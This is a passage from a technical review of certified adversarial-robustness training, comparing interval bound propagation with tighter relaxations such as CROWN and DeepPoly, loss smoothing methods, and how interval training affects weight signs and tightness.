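Their first theorem concerns the loss $L_\epsilon$ at the target radius while training is still using a smaller radius, $\epsilon_t$. For a suitable range of step sizes, one step of gradient descent gives

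$$L_\epsilon(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;L_\epsilon(\theta_t)\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\,\frac{\cos^2\varphi_t}{\lVert H_t u_t\rVert}\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the gradients at the current and target radii, $u_t$ is the direction of the current gradient, and $\lVert H_t u_t\rVert$ measures how quickly the target loss's gradient changes along $u_t$. The positive constant $\mu$ depends on how large the gradient is relative to the loss. The guaranteed progress is greatest when the two gradients point the same way and the target loss's gradient changes slowly along $u_t$.

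The second theorem limits how much the gradient can change between two sets of weights:

$$\lVert\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)-\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1)\rVert\le\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\big(2\epsilon\lVert\nabla p_i(\theta_1)\rVert+R\,\lVert\nabla p_i(\theta_2)-\nabla p_i(\theta_1)\rVert+C_i\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\big)\Big]$$

All gradients are with respect to the weights, $i$ runs over the classes, $R$ limits the size of the inputs, and $C_i$ depends on how smoothly $q_i$ and the predicted probabilities change. For IBP, the first two terms vanish. For the other relaxations, the first term remains no matter how short the step is, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst input to a different corner of the box. That term grows with $\epsilon$, which would fit the finding that IBP's advantage appears only at larger radii.

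This doesn't prove that IBP's loss is smoother. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and IBP's $C_i$ could be larger than the others' because its whole bound is in $q$. Jovanović and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the theorem assumes the gradient of $q$ changes at a limited rate, which excludes any relaxation whose bounds jump. The theorem therefore can't explain the results of hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP (R), the last of which is one of the two tighter methods that Lee and colleagues study. Strictly, the assumption fails for IBP too, since the slope of a ReLU changes abruptly at zero, though IBP's bounds remain continuous there.

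### Smoothness during training

Lee and colleagues' measurements don't depend on these assumptions. They trained a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with IBP, CROWN-IBP (R) and CAP, raising the radius from 0 to 8/255 over 120 epochs. Lee and colleagues define three measures in their conference slides:

- loss variation, the change in the loss along the gradient direction, up to five times the normal step;
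- gradient difference, the distance between the gradients at two successive steps;
- cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between those gradients.

IBP's loss variation stayed small throughout, while CAP and CROWN-IBP (R) had large variations. CAP's gradients were least stable early in the ramp, and CROWN-IBP (R)'s were least stable in the middle. Momentum reuses past gradients, so it is less useful when successive gradients point in different directions.

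Near the start of the ramp, the tighter bounds gave lower losses: 0.85 for CAP and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R), against 1.64 for IBP. By the end the order had changed, and the best certified accuracies were 26.8% for IBP, 26.1% for CAP and 24.2% for CROWN-IBP (R). Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that training with a tight bound quickly finds weights suited to a small radius, but then can't move far enough across a rough loss surface to find weights suited to a large one.

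CAP ended within a point of IBP despite its much rougher surface, and roughness alone can't explain a gap that small. In the doctoral thesis that contains this work, *Robustness of deep neural networks to adversarial attack*, Lee (2021) also took one network trained with IBP and one trained with CROWN-IBP (R), and looked for a curve between their weights along which the loss never rises above its values at the two ends. There was such a curve for the IBP loss, but the best curve found for the CROWN-IBP (R) loss crossed a barrier. This suggests that an optimiser using the tighter loss could not easily get from its own solution to IBP's. However, the search tried only curves with a single adjustable control point, so a more winding route without a barrier may exist. The IBP loss also had a barrier between IBP's solution and that of the new method Lee and colleagues designed, so a smooth loss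 does not guarantee an easy path.

### Making CROWN-IBP smoother

The best evidence for the role of smoothness comes from experiments that vary it. CROWN-IBP (R) gives each unstable ReLU a lower line with a slope of 0 or 1, but any slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Lee and colleagues trained variants that choose the slope at random and found that the loss surface generally became smoother as more slopes were 0. Lee's thesis gives the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, listed here from the most zero slopes to the fewest.

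| Chance of slope 1 if $-l>u$ | Chance of slope 1 if $-l\le u$ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.4% |
| 0 | ¼ | 25.5% |
| 0 | ½ | 25.1% |
| 0 | 1 (CROWN-IBP (R)) | 24.3% |
| ½ | 1 | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 21.3% |

Two of the variants have looser bounds and smoother surfaces than CROWN-IBP (R), and they certify about one point more, as the smoothness account predicts. A change of random seed might produce a difference of this size, though. Random slopes could also help for some other reason, such as the noise they add, but a variant with DeepZ's slopes, which aren't random, did slightly better still at 25.7%. The smoothest variant, in the first row, did worse than CROWN-IBP (R), which Lee and colleagues attribute to its loose bounds. The variants in the last two rows are both looser and rougher, so they don't help distinguish between the explanations.

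Lee and colleagues designed their method to have both properties. It uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP does, and chooses the lower slopes for the final backsubstitution.

1. Draw a random slope between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit.
2. Compute the certified loss and its gradient with respect to the slopes.
3. Move every slope by at least 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the result to $[0,1]$.

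The clipping leaves nearly every slope at exactly 0 or 1, and most end at 0 because lowering a slope usually tightens the bound. The loss stays sound because any choice of slopes gives a valid bound. On a fixed network, these slopes gave a tighter bound on average than CROWN-IBP's, DeepZ's or random ones. However, the network had been trained with the new method, which probably favoured its slopes. During training, the new method's loss surface was about as smooth as IBP's.

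The next table compares its certified accuracy with the best of IBP, CROWN-IBP (R) and CAP in Lee and colleagues' own runs.

| Setting | New method | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.6% | 97.9% (CROWN-IBP (R)) |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.7% | 93.7% (IBP) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.2% | 89.6% (IBP) |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.6% | 82.0% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 shallow, 2/255 | 50.6% | 51.5% (CAP) |
| CIFAR-10 shallow, 4/255 | 38.5% | 38.1% (CAP) |
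| CIFAR-10 shallow, 6/255 | 33.1% | 31.2% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 shallow, 8/255 | 30.3% | 29.1% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 shallow, 16/255 | 22.1% | 21.7% (IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 deep, 2/255 | 52.1% | 53.8% (CROWN-IBP (R)) |
| CIFAR-10 deep, 8/255 | 31.6% | 29.1% (IBP) |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 60.6% | 62.9% (CAP) |

The new method wins eight of the twelve comparisons and loses the other four, all at the smallest radius tested on each network. Its wins over IBP are evidence that a tighter bound can help when the surface stays smooth. Its wins over CROWN-IBP (R) are harder to interpret, because the new method is both tighter and smoother. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, the full CROWN-IBP method, which finishes training on plain interval bounds, certified 1.5 points more than the new method at 8/255 but over four points less at 2/255. Lee and colleagues attribute its result at 8/255 to the smoothness of the IBP loss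 it ends with.

### Cause or accompaniment

hBox offers the cleanest case for discontinuity. It is never looser than IBP and has the same sensitivity of 1, yet it trains worse, which leaves its jumps as the obvious suspect. The sawtooth experiment makes that more plausible by showing that jumps can do serious damage.

For the other relaxations, the evidence is mostly correlational. Of the five that Jovanović and colleagues tested, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive, but any other trait unique to IBP, such as doing without backsubstitution, would also separate it from the rest. The evidence would be more convincing if the two properties also predicted the order of the other four, but they predict it poorly. CROWN-IBP (R) is both discontinuous and highly sensitive, while DeepZ is only sensitive, yet CROWN-IBP (R) had higher certified accuracy on every dataset and network in the main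 comparison. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the degree of sensitivity could explain this, since CROWN-IBP (R) has the smaller upper limit. Both limits are so far above anything observed that the difference between them is hard to interpret.

Sensitivity also explains the effect of the radius poorly. DeepZ's sensitivity score is high from very early in training, when the radius is still small, yet DeepZ often beats IBP at small radii. Discontinuity explains the effect somewhat better, because a smaller box leaves fewer units unstable, so CROWN's loss has fewer places where it can jump.

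Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that each property's effect is hard to quantify and may depend on the dataset and network. Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by smoothing the loss without changing the relaxation. They too say it is unknown whether discontinuity, sensitivity and lack of smoothness are the only causes.

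## Attempts to make tighter relaxations trainable

If tighter relaxations underperform because of their loss surface, improving that surface should let them train better networks than IBP does. The first attempts changed the relaxations, while later ones kept the relaxation and changed the loss, most directly by averaging it over nearby weights.

### Modifying the relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues searched systematically for relaxations with better continuity or sensitivity. They listed the combinations of simple lower and upper lines for units that are off, unstable or on, and discarded those that were unsound or clearly worse than another. They also added versions that switch gradually between lines, and versions that take $l$ and $u$ from interval arithmetic. This produced more than a dozen new relaxations, but none beat IBP for training the two MNIST networks.

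Most repairs made some other property worse. A variant called CROWN-1 always gives unstable units the lower line $x$. This removes the jumps caused by CROWN switching between lines, but creates a new jump where a unit turns off. In the one-weight network from the previous section, with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$, CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past 0, while CROWN-1's drops from 1 to $-1$ as $w$ rises past $-1$. CROWN-1-C also uses the line $x$ for units that are off, which makes the bound continuous but loose. In the same network, the bound equals $w$, so at $w=-3$ it is $-3$, although the output is exactly 1.

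| Variant | Change | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-0 | lower line always $0$ for unstable units | no switching | slightly looser, new jumps where $l=0$ |
| CROWN-1 | lower line always $x$ for unstable units | no switching | slightly looser, new jumps where $u=0$ |
| CROWN-0-C | CROWN-0, with the constant $l$ as lower line for units that are on | continuous | looser, though still tighter than IBP |
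| CROWN-1-C | CROWN-1, with $x$ as lower line for units that are off | continuous | far too loose |
| CROWN-0-Tria | CROWN-0, with upper line $x-l$ for unstable units | low sensitivity | looser, still discontinuous |

DeepZ is continuous but sensitive. Replacing its sloped lines with the constants $0$ and $u$ removes the sensitivity but turns it into hBox, which is discontinuous and has looser bounds.

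The trade-off between continuity and tightness is most extreme when the intervals in the loosened versions of IBP from the previous section are widened further. At $\omega=3$, the continuous version averages 45.4% certified accuracy, while the tighter sawtooth version with one tooth per unit averages 73.8%. With ten teeth per unit, the average falls to 32.7% because some runs collapse. At $\omega=0.01$, the choice of version makes little difference, with all of them between 85.4% and 86.2%.

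The modified relaxations are inconclusive as tests of cause because nearly every repair also loosened the bounds. A poor result could come from the lost tightness or from a remaining defect.

### A version of CROWN that is never looser than IBP

In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) had studied CROWN-0's lines for a different reason, to explain why CROWN gives looser bounds than IBP on networks trained with IBP. They prove that CROWN becomes IBP if every unit gets constant lines, and that tighter lines always give tighter final bounds. CROWN can therefore be looser than IBP only where one of its lines is looser than the corresponding constant line.

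CROWN can be looser than IBP when it uses the lower line $x$, because that line is negative for part of an unstable unit's range, where IBP's lower bound is 0. A valid lower line can't be above 0 where the ReLU outputs 0, so the only line that is never below IBP's is 0. With this lower line, CROWN is at least as tight as IBP on every network. In the example from the first section with $c=\tfrac12$, the change raises CROWN's lower bound from $-1$ to $0$, the same as IBP's.

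Lyu and colleagues tested this on a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP. At 8/255, IBP certifies 29.90%. CROWN-IBP (R) certifies 14.34% with its usual lines and 29.99% with the lower line fixed at 0. On an ordinarily trained network, though, the usual lines generally gave tighter bounds than the fixed line that provides the guarantee.

CROWN-0 is therefore a similar case to hBox. CROWN-0 training could have found weights at least as good as IBP's by its own measure, yet it did no better than IBP. The guarantee that such weights exist may matter little in practice, since the extra tightness gained less than 0.1 points on IBP's weights. Lyu and colleagues attribute this small gain to units that are always off. More than 95% of units are unstable in their ordinarily trained network, but IBP training leaves most units off, and the two relaxations use the same bounding lines for those units.

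A unit that is off always outputs 0 and passes no gradient back, so Lyu and colleagues suspected that having so many of them limits a network's performance. They replaced the ReLU with ParamRamp, which has a small slope below zero and is flat above a value learned for each unit. A unit can then suppress perturbations at both ends of its input range. They trained with the existing IBP and CROWN-IBP losses. The table compares ParamRamp's certified accuracies with Gowal's and Zhang's published figures for the ReLU.

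| Setting | IBP, ReLU | IBP, ParamRamp | CROWN-IBP, ReLU | CROWN-IBP, ParamRamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 52.16% | 53.97% | 54.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 32.74% | 33.06% | 34.81% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.20% | 89.10% | 87.94% | 89.32% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ParamRamp activation function cuts CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP from nine points to two. The tighter bound may therefore have helped partly because it switched off fewer units, which a different activation function can achieve without changing the bound. Even a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 below zero matches ParamRamp under IBP training at this radius when the verifier uses tighter linear bounds (52.7% against 52.5%).

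Jovanović and colleagues cite this work as a sign that a tight relaxation with all the right properties may exist. That reads too much into the work, because the new linear bounds were used only to verify the networks after training.

### Penalising the size of the output set

Certified losses usually look at one point, the worst corner of the bounds. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, use the whole set instead. They propagate a zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are directions in which the set extends. For ReLUs, their rule for enclosing a unit's output is the same as DeepZ's. With $n$ classes and a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

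$$(1-\gamma)\,L(c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss at the centre of the output set, and the second measures the set's size. Lowering the second term shrinks the set towards its centre. The sum is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, although the zonotope soundly encloses the outputs.

One of their experiments changes only the relaxation. On MNIST, training with zonotopes gave 96.13% certified accuracy (standard deviation 0.13 points), and using interval bounds in the same loss gave 95.35% (0.27 points). Both networks were verified with a single zonotope pass, which could favour the one trained with zonotopes. However, the IBP-trained network's accuracy under attack was only 96.11%, so even a perfect verifier could barely have raised its certified accuracy to the zonotope-trained network's level.

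The comparisons with other methods are less clear. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, set-based training certified 37.8% and ordinary IBP training 36.8%, but set-based training had far higher natural accuracy (63.9% against 46.5%) and accuracy under attack (55.2% against 42.1%). A stronger verifier might therefore show a large advantage, particularly as Koller and colleagues deliberately avoid slow complete verifiers. But on SVHN at 0.01, IBP certified more, at 46.9% against 39.6%, and on TinyImageNet set-based training certified almost nothing.

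All these radii are small, and DeepZ often beats IBP at small radii with the usual worst-case loss. Koller and colleagues did not combine zonotopes with that loss in training, so the gain on MNIST could come from the zonotopes alone.

### Averaging the loss over nearby weights

Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation as it is and smooth the loss surface. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random perturbations of them:

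$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\xi)\big]$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how far the perturbations reach. The gradient of the average can be written as

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[\xi\,L(\theta+\xi)\big]$$

This formula uses values of $L$ but not its derivatives, so it is defined even where $L$ is discontinuous. Balauca and colleagues prove that $L_\sigma$ is continuous and infinitely differentiable if $L$ doesn't grow too fast, and that its slope is bounded if the weights stay within a bounded region. They also prove that smoothing makes local minima shallower, assuming $\sigma$ is small enough that the loss farther from the minimum doesn't matter.

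In the one-weight example, gradient descent on CROWN's lower bound started at $w=0.5$ and ran over the jump at $w=0$. After smoothing, that bound has the slope

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{w}{\sigma}\Big)-\frac1\sigma\,\varphi\Big(\frac{w}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The first term averages the ordinary slopes on either side, and the second comes from the jump. With $\sigma=0.25$ and the same start and learning rate, gradient descent now settles near $w=0.28$, just short of the jump, where the original bound is also 0.28.

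The theorem doesn't guarantee that the lowest point of $L_\sigma$ is near that of $L$. Bad minima remain if $\sigma$ is too small, and good ones disappear or move if it is too large. No one can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways.

Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) needs only loss values:

1. Draw 128 random perturbations $\xi_i$ of the weights.
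2. Compute the certified loss at $\theta+\xi_i$ and at $\theta-\xi_i$.
3. Multiply each $\xi_i$ by the difference between its two losses and add up the results. This estimates the direction of the smoothed gradient.
4. Move $\theta$ against that direction, and adjust $\sigma$ according to whether larger or smaller perturbations gave lower losses.

Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) is much cheaper:

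1. Draw two random perturbations of the weights.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient of the certified loss at each perturbed point.
3. Average the two gradients and take a step.
4. Reduce $\sigma$ whenever the learning rate drops.

RGS has a theoretical gap because ordinary gradients don't account for jumps in the loss. In the one-weight example, it recovers the first term of the slope, $\Phi(w/\sigma)$, but misses the second. The first term is always positive, so RGS would still move $w$ past the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't generally follow the smoothed loss when the original is discontinuous, and that with several weights it may not minimise any single loss. They use it because it had worked in practice elsewhere.

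### Results with PGPE

Balauca and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights, with and without PGPE. They certified every network with MN-BAB, a complete verifier, so the scores depend much less on how well a relaxation suits the network trained with it. DeepPoly is the same relaxation as CROWN. The table gives certified accuracies.

| Setting | Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | PGPE |
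|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% |
| | hBox | 88.18% | 90.57% |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 88.76% | 90.23% |
| | DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 77.23% | 74.00% |
| | hBox | 57.86% | 70.52% |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.55% | 71.95% |
| | DeepPoly | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 37.69% | 34.09% |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 35.75% | 37.51% |
| | DeepPoly | 36.72% | 38.95% |
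| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 25.72% | 21.75% |
| | CROWN-IBP (R) | 22.66% | 21.40% |
| | DeepPoly | 22.97% | 22.19% |

IBP scores highest in all four settings when training uses ordinary gradients, and DeepPoly scores highest when it uses PGPE. DeepPoly with PGPE also beats IBP with ordinary gradients at the two small radii, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. IBP with ordinary gradients is still better at the large radii, and PGPE lowers the scores of the tighter relaxations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

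The PGPE column is not a fair comparison of the relaxations. PGPE trains slowly, so Balauca and colleagues started it from adversarially trained networks, on which IBP's bounds are very loose and DeepPoly's much tighter. IBP therefore needed the most improvement, and it had to rely on poor gradient estimates because 128 perturbations cover only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. IBP's loss is already continuous, so its drop of three to four points probably comes from these two disadvantages.

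It is also unclear how much PGPE contributed to the good scores. In a separate MNIST test that varied the number of loss evaluations per step, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. DeepPoly with PGPE raised that to 94.19% with 256 evaluations and to 94.50% with 1,024, after almost 1,200 GPU-hours. The main comparison uses another setting and gives no scores for its starting networks, so a strong starting network may explain part of DeepPoly's result there too.

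hBox offers some evidence that jumps did real damage. It gains almost 13 points on MNIST at 0.3, more than any other relaxation, and jumps are its one known defect. But it still ends 3.5 points behind IBP under PGPE, although both began from adversarially trained weights and hBox is never looser. Either the estimated smoothing left part of the problem in place or something else is wrong with hBox's loss.

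### Results with RGS

RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same initial weights and training schedule as ordinary certified training. On the three-layer network for MNIST at 0.1, it changes certified accuracies as follows.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Ordinary gradients | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.55 | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 1.68 | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 2.93 | 90.04% | 91.88% |

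After smoothing, the ranking by certified accuracy matches the ranking by tightness. Smoothing helps DeepPoly more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, raising its certified accuracy from 36.72% to 41.14%, compared with 37.69% for ordinary IBP. On a still smaller MNIST network with 1,100 weights, DeepPoly scores 68.47% without smoothing and 82.66% with RGS, close to IBP's 82.46%. PGPE reaches 85.00% on that network. Using PGPE to train with α-CROWN, a tighter relative of DeepPoly that adjusts the lower lines separately for each input, adds only 0.15 points.

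These results are the best evidence that the loss surface limits DeepPoly, because only the smoothing changed. If random noise in the weights made networks more robust in general, IBP should have improved too, but it lost 0.8 points. However, the differences on the three-layer MNIST network are small, and Balauca and colleagues don't report how much results vary between seeds.

It is less clear that smoothing works for the reason given. When Balauca and colleagues plotted DeepPoly's loss on an adversarially trained network, smoothing with $\sigma=0.00005$ removed a bad local minimum, but $\sigma=0.0005$ flattened the loss almost completely, and they call that too strong. Yet both methods start training at $\sigma=0.001$, which is twice as large. RGS also can't detect jumps in the loss, so any benefit it has probably comes from smoothing the roughness between them.

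### DeepPoly without smoothing on a larger network

RGS is fast enough for a five-layer network. The next table covers CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. MTL-IBP adds an attack loss to the IBP loss, so the combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% |
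| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |

DeepPoly with RGS leads IBP by 9.6 points, but DeepPoly with ordinary gradients already leads by 7.8, so smoothing accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. The paradox hardly arose in this setting, even though IBP had narrowly beaten DeepPoly on the three-layer network at the same radius. On MNIST at 0.1, the five-layer network reaches 95.82% certified accuracy with IBP and 95.95% with unsmoothed DeepPoly, so there too DeepPoly at least matches IBP without smoothing. RGS adds another 1.2 points.

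Differences in tuning seem unlikely to explain DeepPoly's lead. IBP and DeepPoly trained on the same schedule of 160 passes over CIFAR-10, with the radius rising over the first 80, and both began from the initial weights that Shi and colleagues designed for IBP. RGS used the same settings, with a fixed initial $\sigma$. Only MTL-IBP and similar methods had an extensive search over their own hyperparameters. A search might still have helped IBP more than DeepPoly, especially since every run trained at the test radius and earlier work found that IBP often does better with a larger one.

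DeepPoly also wins only when the networks are the same size. On a wider five-layer network, DeepPoly with RGS certifies 59.34% and MTL-IBP certifies 56.36%. But MTL-IBP can train the standard seven-layer network, which has 17.2 million weights, and certifies 63.24% with it. DeepPoly is too computationally demanding for that network, even without smoothing. Based on the published time per pass, training the small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 takes about 350 GPU-hours with DeepPoly and RGS, compared with one for IBP and about three for MTL-IBP. With a fixed amount of computing time, training a larger network with the looser bound is the better choice.

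### Large radii

Smoothing did not remove IBP's advantage at 8/255. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy is 29.12% with IBP training and 25.25% with DeepPoly and RGS. The DeepPoly network is less robust, because its accuracy under attack is only 25.93% and no verifier could certify more than that.

Balauca and colleagues then continued training from IBP's finished weights, using DeepPoly and RGS. Certified accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 29.12% to 29.25%, and from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3, level with MTL-IBP. Some of this gain may come from the extra training time, but the CIFAR-10 result also shows that the DeepPoly loss doesn't move a network away from good weights. Training with the same loss and smoothing from the usual starting point gave a certified accuracy four points lower.

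An obstacle that RGS can't remove, such as the jumps, might explain this. PGPE could in principle deal with jumps, but Balauca and colleagues estimate that it would need 48 GPU-hours for each pass over CIFAR-10 on this network. They think it more likely that large radii leave many more units unstable and that DeepPoly regularises the network too weakly to prevent this. They argue that penalising large weights more heavily would not be enough, because earlier tuning of that penalty for MTL-IBP had not produced the regularisation needed, and because IBP does more to a network than shrink its weights.

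## What interval training does to a network's weights

IBP is very loose on ordinary networks but nearly exact on networks trained with it. Mao and colleagues trace this difference to the signs of the weights. They measure how tight IBP is with propagation tightness, $\tau$, which is the width of the exact output box divided by the width of the IBP box. Smaller weights can't explain the difference, because they shrink the network's true output range along with the IBP box.

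### Cancellation between paths

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network, which has no ReLUs. With two layers, the output is $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}x$, and the two boxes have the same centre but different radii:

$$r^*=\big|W^{(2)}W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon\mathbf 1,\qquad r^\dagger=\big|W^{(2)}\big|\,\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon\mathbf 1,\qquad \tau=\frac{r^*}{r^\dagger}$$

Here $r^*$ is the exact radius, $r^\dagger$ is IBP's, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and the division is done separately for each output. An input reaches an output along several paths, one through each hidden unit, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The exact calculation adds the path weights before taking the absolute value, so paths of opposite sign cancel, whereas IBP takes the absolute value of each path weight before adding.

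Without its ReLUs, the small network from the first section has first-layer rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and both output weights are 1. The input $b$ reaches the output through one path of weight 1 and one of weight $-1$. These cancel, so the output is $2a$ and its exact radius is $2\epsilon$. IBP adds the absolute values of $b$'s path weights, $1+1$, and gets a radius of $4\epsilon$, so $\tau=0.5$. The table shows what happens as the second row changes.

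| Second row | Output | Exact radius | IBP radius | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$ | $2a$ | $2\epsilon$ | $4\epsilon$ | 0.50 |
| $(1,-\tfrac12)$ | $2a+\tfrac12 b$ | $2.5\epsilon$ | $3.5\epsilon$ | 0.71 |
| $(1,0)$ | $2a+b$ | $3\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | $2a+2b$ | $4\epsilon$ | $4\epsilon$ | 1 |

With $(1,1)$, IBP is exact, but the two hidden units are identical, so one is redundant. The table also shows that an exact bound does not imply a robust network. An optimiser that minimised the IBP radius by changing only this weight would move from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, which lowers the IBP radius from $4\epsilon$ to $3\epsilon$ but raises the true radius from $2\epsilon$ to $3\epsilon$. If it could change the first row too, it could set both rows to $(1,0)$, which gives the original output $2a$ and an exact radius of $2\epsilon$, though again with identical units.

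Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network, for every input box, if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but they are much less expressive. The condition doesn't require nonnegative weights, since all the paths between a given input and output may be negative.

Requiring IBP to be exact still restricts the signs of a network's connections. Suppose that no weight is zero, and consider any two inputs and two outputs. Four paths connect them through any given hidden unit. The product of the four path weights is positive because it includes each of the four individual weights twice. If IBP is exact, each path has the same sign as the whole connection between its input and output, so the product of the four connections' signs must also be positive, and any three signs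 determine the fourth. A network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs can therefore choose only $2d-1$ of its $d^2$ signs freely, or 19 out of 100 when $d=10$. For example, no such network can compute both $a+b$ and $a-b$ with exact IBP bounds, because three of the signs are positive and one is negative.

Zero weights loosen the restriction. If one hidden unit computes $a+b$, another computes $a-b$, and each output depends on only one of them, IBP is exact again. With more layers, more paths have to agree in sign.

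The same cancellation problem arises in networks that read a sequence and update an internal state at every step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that if each update only multiplies every state coordinate by a non-negative number, repeating it adds no imprecision beyond what IBP loses in bounding the individual updates. Repeating an update that rotates the state does add imprecision. In one of the paper's examples, the update shrinks the state by 15% at each step, but the IBP box grows by more than 20%.

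### Measuring tightness in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, $\tau$ depends on the input, and computing the smallest output box is intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore measure it for an infinitesimally small box. No ReLU is unstable in such a box, so the network is linear there:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\big|W^{(L)}D_{L-1}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D_1W^{(1)}\big|\,\mathbf 1}{\big|W^{(L)}\big|D_{L-1}\big|W^{(L-1)}\big|\cdots D_1\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\mathbf 1}$$

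Each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at $x$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. An off unit drops out of both products, along with any conflicting paths through it. Switching units off is therefore one way to make IBP tighter, which fits Shi and colleagues' observation that IBP training switches off many units.

Mao and colleagues compared this local value with the true one, which they computed by mixed-integer programming for a three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST the average error was below 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, the training radius, and 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the local value overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%. These errors are much smaller than the differences between training methods, but the MNIST benchmarks also use larger radii, 0.3 and 0.4.

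### Random networks start out loose

Before training, the weights have random signs, so the paths between an input and an output mostly conflict. A sum of $n$ random terms with mixed signs typically has a size of order $\sqrt n$, whereas the sum of their absolute values is of order $n$. For a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden units and normally distributed weights, the ratio of the expected widths is

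$$\tau(n)=\frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is 0.79 for two hidden units and 0.056 for 500. Depth makes it much worse, because a network with $L$ layers has at most $\tau(n)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, with $n$ now the width of its narrowest hidden layer. Six layers of 500 units start at 0.0002 or less. ReLUs help slightly. In a wide two-layer network they raise $\tau$ by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, because half of the units are off.

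The formula does not include the variance of the weights, so Shi and colleagues' initialisation does not raise $\tau$. It sets the variance to keep the IBP box the same width from layer to layer. With this initialisation, Mao and colleagues found that $\tau$ fell exponentially as they added layers, while the IBP loss hardly changed.

Earlier work had concentrated on the width of the intervals. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that IBP training keeps the intervals in hidden layers narrow even without a penalty on their width, unless $\epsilon$ rises too quickly. Adding such a penalty made them narrower by a few orders of magnitude. But a narrow interval can still be far wider than the true range.

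### Why training raises tightness

Let $W^*$ be the absolute value of the product of all the weight matrices and $W^\dagger$ the product of their absolute values, so that these matrices give the exact and IBP radii. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the average IBP loss at radius $\epsilon$, which makes $R(0)$ the ordinary loss. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks that, under certain conditions,

$$\big\langle\nabla_\theta\big(R(\epsilon)-R(0)\big),\;\nabla_\theta\tau\big\rangle\;\le\;0$$

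A small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the IBP box does not reduce $\tau$, and usually increases it. The theorem assumes cross-entropy loss, input coordinates between $-1$ and $1$, and the following two properties.

- The ratio is the same for every pair of input and output: $W^*=\tau W^\dagger$.
- As the weights change, each entry of $W^*$ changes proportionally more slowly than the same entry of $W^\dagger$. Precisely, $\lVert\nabla\log W^*_{ij}\rVert\le c\,\lVert\nabla\log W^\dagger_{ij}\rVert$ for some $c<1$ that satisfies $2Mc(1+c)\le1-c$, where $M$ is the largest row sum of $W^*$.

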